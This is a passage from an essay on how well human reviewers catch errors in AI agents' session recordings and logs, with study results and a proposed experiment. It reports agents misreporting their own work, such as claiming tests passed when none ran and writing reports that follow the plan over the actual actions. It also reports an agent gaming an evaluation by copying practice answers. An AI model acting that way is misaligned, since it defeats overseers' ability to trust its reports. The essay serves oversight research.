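| 133 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

These figures are upper limits, because the reviewer also has to recognise the error. A reviewer who recognises it half the time when looking at the right step would find it in only 5% of cases with 14 checks. At 10 seconds each, 133 checks would take about 22 minutes, which is longer than watching the 15-minute version of the session with the waits removed.

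Random checks work better across many sessions than within one. If 20 sessions each contain one error hidden in this way, a reviewer who makes 14 random checks per session has an 88% chance of opening at least one of the faulty steps. A team could then learn that its agent's demonstrations leave out errors, even though most of the individual errors would go undetected.

The reviewer can improve the chance of finding the error by concentrating on risky steps, such as payments, deletions and changes to settings. Suppose 35 of the omitted steps are risky and there is a 70% chance that the error is among them. Using all 14 checks on those steps raises the chance of opening the right one to 0.7 × 14 ÷ 35 = 28%, but the reviewer will miss an error anywhere else. The reviewer should always draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't know which steps will be checked.

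## Experiments with people reviewing agent runs

Checking omitted steps works only if the reviewer recognises an error once it is on screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, provides the most relevant evidence on how often people do so, from three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. They used or reviewed Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that lists its steps as text beside a series of screenshots. Clicking an icon next to a step opens the matching screenshot.

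### Errors in ordinary use

The first study gave people three tasks to run at once, because users often leave an agent working while they do something else. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and retry, so a wrong result meant that both the participant and the agent had missed something.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a basket | 9 | 1 |
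| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

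The one failed pizza order shows the risk of relying on the log. The participant had added two side dishes and believed the log when it showed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two.

Some people saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three ways to condense the steps

Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand:

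- A *flowchart* shows the main actions in order.
- A *citation* display gives a short written justification, with underlined phrases that open screenshots.
- A *specification* lists the task's requirements, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent made.

Twelve people, eight of them from the opening study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Each display came with three questions, and the agent had answered two of them wrongly. The full list of steps was always available. The published percentages imply these counts:

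| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own questions and only two wrong answers, so the specification may look best because its pair was easier. Chance could also explain the gap. If every judgement is treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the specification's lead over the flowchart runs from −2 to 54 percentage points. People also spent over two minutes longer with the specification, which may have helped them.

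No participant judged answers using only the original full list of steps, so the study can't show whether any of the displays was better than that list. Participants ranked the full list last for overall preference but first for helping them check an answer.

### A linked interface

The final study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full list of steps. Selecting a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted the evidence. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross.

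Twelve new people judged eight answers each, four with the ordinary display and four with the linked one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks went with each, and asked people to spend about five minutes on each answer.

| Measure | Ordinary display | Linked interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
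| Time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, all judgements | 4.2 out of 7 | 4.6 out of 7 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 out of 7 | 4.8 out of 7 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. In the last row, confidence rose by 1.18 points and the spread was about 1.34, which gives 0.88 before the correction and about 0.85 after it.

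People made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary display and 37 with the linked one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers. The false acceptance rate was 11 in 24, or 46%, in both conditions.

The change in confidence could matter more than the small time saving. With the ordinary display, people were about 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one. A team could have used that gap by rechecking the least confident verdicts. The gap disappeared with the linked interface, where average confidence was 4.7 for right answers and 4.8 for wrong ones.

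The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers placed them based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a tick. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident". Some annotators may have deferred to the Universal Verifier in the same way.

### What 12 people can settle

Converted to the original units, the table's *g* of 0.18 for accuracy is a gain of about 4 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 12 points worse to 22 points better. The interval for time runs from about 78 seconds faster to 50 seconds slower. The study is therefore consistent with the interface either helping a great deal or doing harm.

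The equal numbers of missed errors are also inconclusive. A rough 95% interval for the difference in false acceptance rates extends 28 percentage points in either direction. The linked interface could have halved the rate in the long run and still produced this result by chance.

The rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers is the only effect whose interval excludes zero, and it only just does so. The estimate is based on 11 wrong acceptances with each display. Twelve people made those 22 judgements, so some made more than one, and the interval is probably too narrow.

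Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Someone reviewing the worked session can't place the order again to see what happens.

### Why a sensible sequence reassures people

People who accepted wrong answers in the comparison of three displays often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they might have done the same. People using the flowchart, which shows the process most prominently, caught the smallest share of errors.

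This reasoning isn't foolish. A bad plan usually leads to a bad answer, and one participant caught an error because the flowchart lacked a step that the question required. But a sensible plan is weak evidence of success if most failures also follow sensible plans. Suppose that 95% of successful runs and 80% of failed ones have a sensible sequence of steps. A reviewer who starts with a 50% belief in success should raise it only to

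0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%.

A flowchart of the worked session would show these steps: find the paper, fill the basket, check out, copy the cost and save the file. A careful person would take the same steps, and all five errors could occur without changing the chart. This kind of display mainly reveals errors in the plan, which were also easier for the OSReward judges to catch.

The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing the kinds of information they would have looked for themselves. Others didn't open all the screenshots that supported a claim, or thought they had checked thoroughly when they hadn't. Another complained about citations that "we can only validate by the path they go through". Following that path won't reveal a source the agent never consulted. In the recipe task, the agent often failed to scroll to a section whose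 heading was already visible, and a reviewer who followed its screenshots would have missed the section's contents too.

If the sequence comes from the agent's own report, it may also be neater than what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' plans, action logs and final reports from real sessions. Across 5,115 sessions, reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. When an agent followed its plan, the order of events in its report tended to match the log. The further the agent departed from its plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead.

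That comparison used only six broad types of action, and a typical report contained just four claims, so the measure is coarse. The comparison also doesn't show that agents intend to mislead anyone. But reviewers have reason to be cautious, because a person who would have made the same plan will find such a report convincing even where the agent did something else. In one case, an agent reported that all tests had passed, although the log contained only text searches through the test files and no test run.

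### Why removing the sequence disorients people

People caught the most errors with the specification, which drops the story and shows only the requirements with their evidence, but they found it confusing. One said the context was "very torn apart". Participants went back to the full list of steps eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

People seem to use the order of events in at least two ways. They compare the agent's route with the one they would have taken, and look closer where the two differ. They also use the order to work out how far an error spreads. One participant explained that an early mistake makes everything after it suspect, and that this was hard to judge when the citations showed steps out of order.

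Order also gives a single picture its meaning. An empty basket is alarming before the order in the worked session and normal after it.

The linked interface included requirements for checking and the full steps for context. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they cited a reasonable process as their justification less often than with the three earlier displays. However, some of their reassurance may have come from other parts of the interface instead. One participant accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, which is little evidence that the agent had carried them out.

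A little disorientation might even help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that losing the context could make people think harder, which would fit the specification's longer times and higher catch rate, but they did not test this separately.

### Looking up facts in a trace

Studies of other tools report much larger gains, but they asked people to do something easier.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a viewer that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and use of time. Eight people answered set questions about two runs, using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other. The questions included directions to the relevant information.

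*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) describes a tool that turns a coding agent's log into a graph. Five people searched sets of 25 logs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a thought longer than 700 characters.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram and marks failed ones in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about short excerpts, five in each format. The questions covered what the agent did, where an error was and what caused it.

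| Study | Comparison | Time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 8 people | Existing dashboard | 145 to 90 seconds per question | 80% to 93% |
| Jyu and colleagues, 5 people | Command-line viewer | Up to 10 minutes for five tasks | 2 of 25 to 21 of 25 |
| Yan and colleagues, 20 people | Text log | 99.7 to 44.0 seconds per question | 76% to 95% |

Each of the eight participants in the AgentGUI experiment used both tools, which makes the result stronger than the small sample might suggest. The researchers tried all 256 combinations of plus and minus signs on the eight differences in time. Only six gave an average at least as extreme as the real one, so *p* = 6 ÷ 256 = 0.023. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because one score of 50% on the dashboard contributed to it. The researchers also removed a question that had no correct answer and accepted more answers to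 two others.

The Graphectory comparison is weaker. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice could have helped them with the graph. Jyu and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks may favour visual search. A graph makes repeated commands easier to find, but this doesn't show that it helps reviewers identify incorrect commands.

VibeTrace has the best evidence of the three because it had more participants and balanced how formats were assigned. But participants were asked where the error was, so they knew there was one, and the multiple-choice answers narrowed the search further. Its red marks also cover only actions that failed technically.

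These studies tested people on text and tool records and, like the slider experiments, told them what to look for. Reviewers with a specific question may well get similar benefits from an action-indexed recording. In a separate test of VibeTrace with eight experienced users, Yan and colleagues observed that people often look for particular answers rather than reconstructing the whole run.

One of the AgentGUI runs would make a good test of whether people notice a problem without being prompted. The agent was supposed to improve a set of instructions for answering medical questions. Instead, it spoiled them by copying in the practice answers, and scored 100% on the practice questions but 42% on the real test. The study reports how well people answered its set questions, but not how many would have noticed the copying on their own.

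### Ratings of condensed views

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing condensed and full views of the same work. Fourteen researchers reviewed two long research runs, one in an ordinary chat workspace and one in Atlas, which adds a tree of the agent's decisions and several ways to arrange its results. Both included the full transcript. Participants reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work less demanding.

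Atlas addresses a kind of problem that matters for review, such as an agent discarding partially correct answers when it scores an experiment. The researcher needs to know about this choice to interpret the findings, but people's ratings can't show whether they noticed it. The linked Magentic-UI interface also made people feel more certain without helping them catch more errors.

Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TraceView*, likewise collected only opinions. Five researchers tried a graph of a coding agent's attempts to repair software and gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5 for efficiency compared with raw logs. The study did not measure time or accuracy.

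### Errors that reviewers had to discover

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to open-ended review. Thirty-six people used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed, and in two it contained a planted defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that passing those checks didn't guarantee correct code.

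People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each person got:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed the defect in other ways. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should return to zero.

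Most failures happened before the decisive evidence appeared. Once it did, people recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. This is encouraging for condensed views that select the right moments, but it probably overstates how well a passive viewer would do, because people who invent a test already have its subject, such as refunds, in mind. Someone shown a picture of the basket may not be thinking about delivery plans.

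In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed it. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This doesn't prove that spending more time improves review, because finding a defect also gives a person more work to do.

People may stay alert only briefly after seeing a failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after people had seen how they had done.

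### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether people find as many unexpected errors in a condensed version of a screen recording as in the full recording. Their strengths and faults suggest how to run such a test.

**Recordings.** Researchers would plant errors in copies of real agent sessions and keep a clean copy of each session to measure false alarms. The errors should be as varied as the five in the worked session. Planting them would give the researchers a complete list of errors, which the marked usability recordings lacked and which is hard to get for medical video.

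Each session should be shown in both views, with different people seeing each one. Otherwise, an easy session could make one view look better, as may have happened in the comparison of three Magentic-UI displays. Both groups should have the same access to the saved file and the shop account. If only one group could open the file, that group would find the failed save (E) whichever view it used.

Both groups need the same time limit, such as 15 minutes for a 40-minute session. Otherwise, one group might do better only because it spent longer. People with the full recording would have to speed it up or skip parts, as busy reviewers already do. A third group with unlimited time could show how many errors reviewers can find at all.

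**Instructions.** Reviewers should know what the user asked for but not what kinds of error to expect. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) is a precedent. Its participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on eight more. They didn't know that the study concerned dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards choices they didn't intend, such as a renewal box ticked by default. They watched the agent live, so the study didn't test how people review recordings.

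Errors should also be uncommon. Half the answers in the linked-interface study were wrong, which would make most people more suspicious than they are at work. Researchers should give no feedback between sessions and report each person's first faulty session separately, in case finding one error makes people more watchful.

**Measures.** The main result would be the share of planted errors that reviewers identify, since a reviewer can reject a session for the wrong reason. Researchers should also measure false acceptance, false alarms and confidence when wrong. A log of what was on each reviewer's screen would let them separate three stages:

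chance of finding an error = chance it is shown × chance of noticing it × chance of judging it wrong.

Suppose the full recording always shows the warning (D), and people notice it 40% of the time and judge it correctly in 80% of those cases. They would find it 32% of the time. Suppose a set of keyframes includes the warning only 53% of the time, but people notice it 70% of the time when it is there. If they again judge it correctly in 80% of the cases where they notice it, they would find it 30% of the time. The totals are almost equal, but slower playback would improve results with the full recording, while better frame selection would improve results with the keyframes.

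Experiments should also report results separately for each type of error, because an average can hide a large drop in one type. For example, if a condensed view raises detection of wrong digits from 80% to 90% but halves detection of warnings from 40% to 20%, the average falls only from 60% to 55%.

**Number of reviewers.** The usual formula for comparing two detection rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of faulty sessions that each group must review:

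*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column adds 10% because judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other. Its figures are based on each person reviewing two faulty sessions, with one error in each.

| Errors found, full and condensed | Faulty sessions reviewed per group | People per group |
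|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 36 | 20 |
| 50% and 30% | 91 | 51 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 212 |

The linked-interface study had 24 judgements of wrong answers per display, too few even for the first row. A study of that size could not show that condensed viewing is safe just by finding no significant difference. To show that reviewers using condensed viewing miss at most 10 percentage points more errors than those using full viewing, researchers would need about 310 faulty sessions per group, assuming the two views are equally good. They would need more sessions to get reliable results for each type of error.

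If each of the 424 people in the last row reviewed two faulty sessions and six clean ones, at 15 minutes per session, the reviewing would take 848 hours. A pilot with 40 people could at least detect a drop from 50% to 20%.

The choice of reviewers matters as well as the number. In the coding study, beginners fixed hidden defects in 17% of cases and advanced programmers in 57%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. For the worked session, someone who orders office supplies might therefore be a better reviewer than someone who builds agents.

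Even a large experiment would cover only part of how people supervise agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Someone who helped plan the paper order would watch the recording knowing things a recruited reviewer doesn't, such as whether the office already has a delivery plan.
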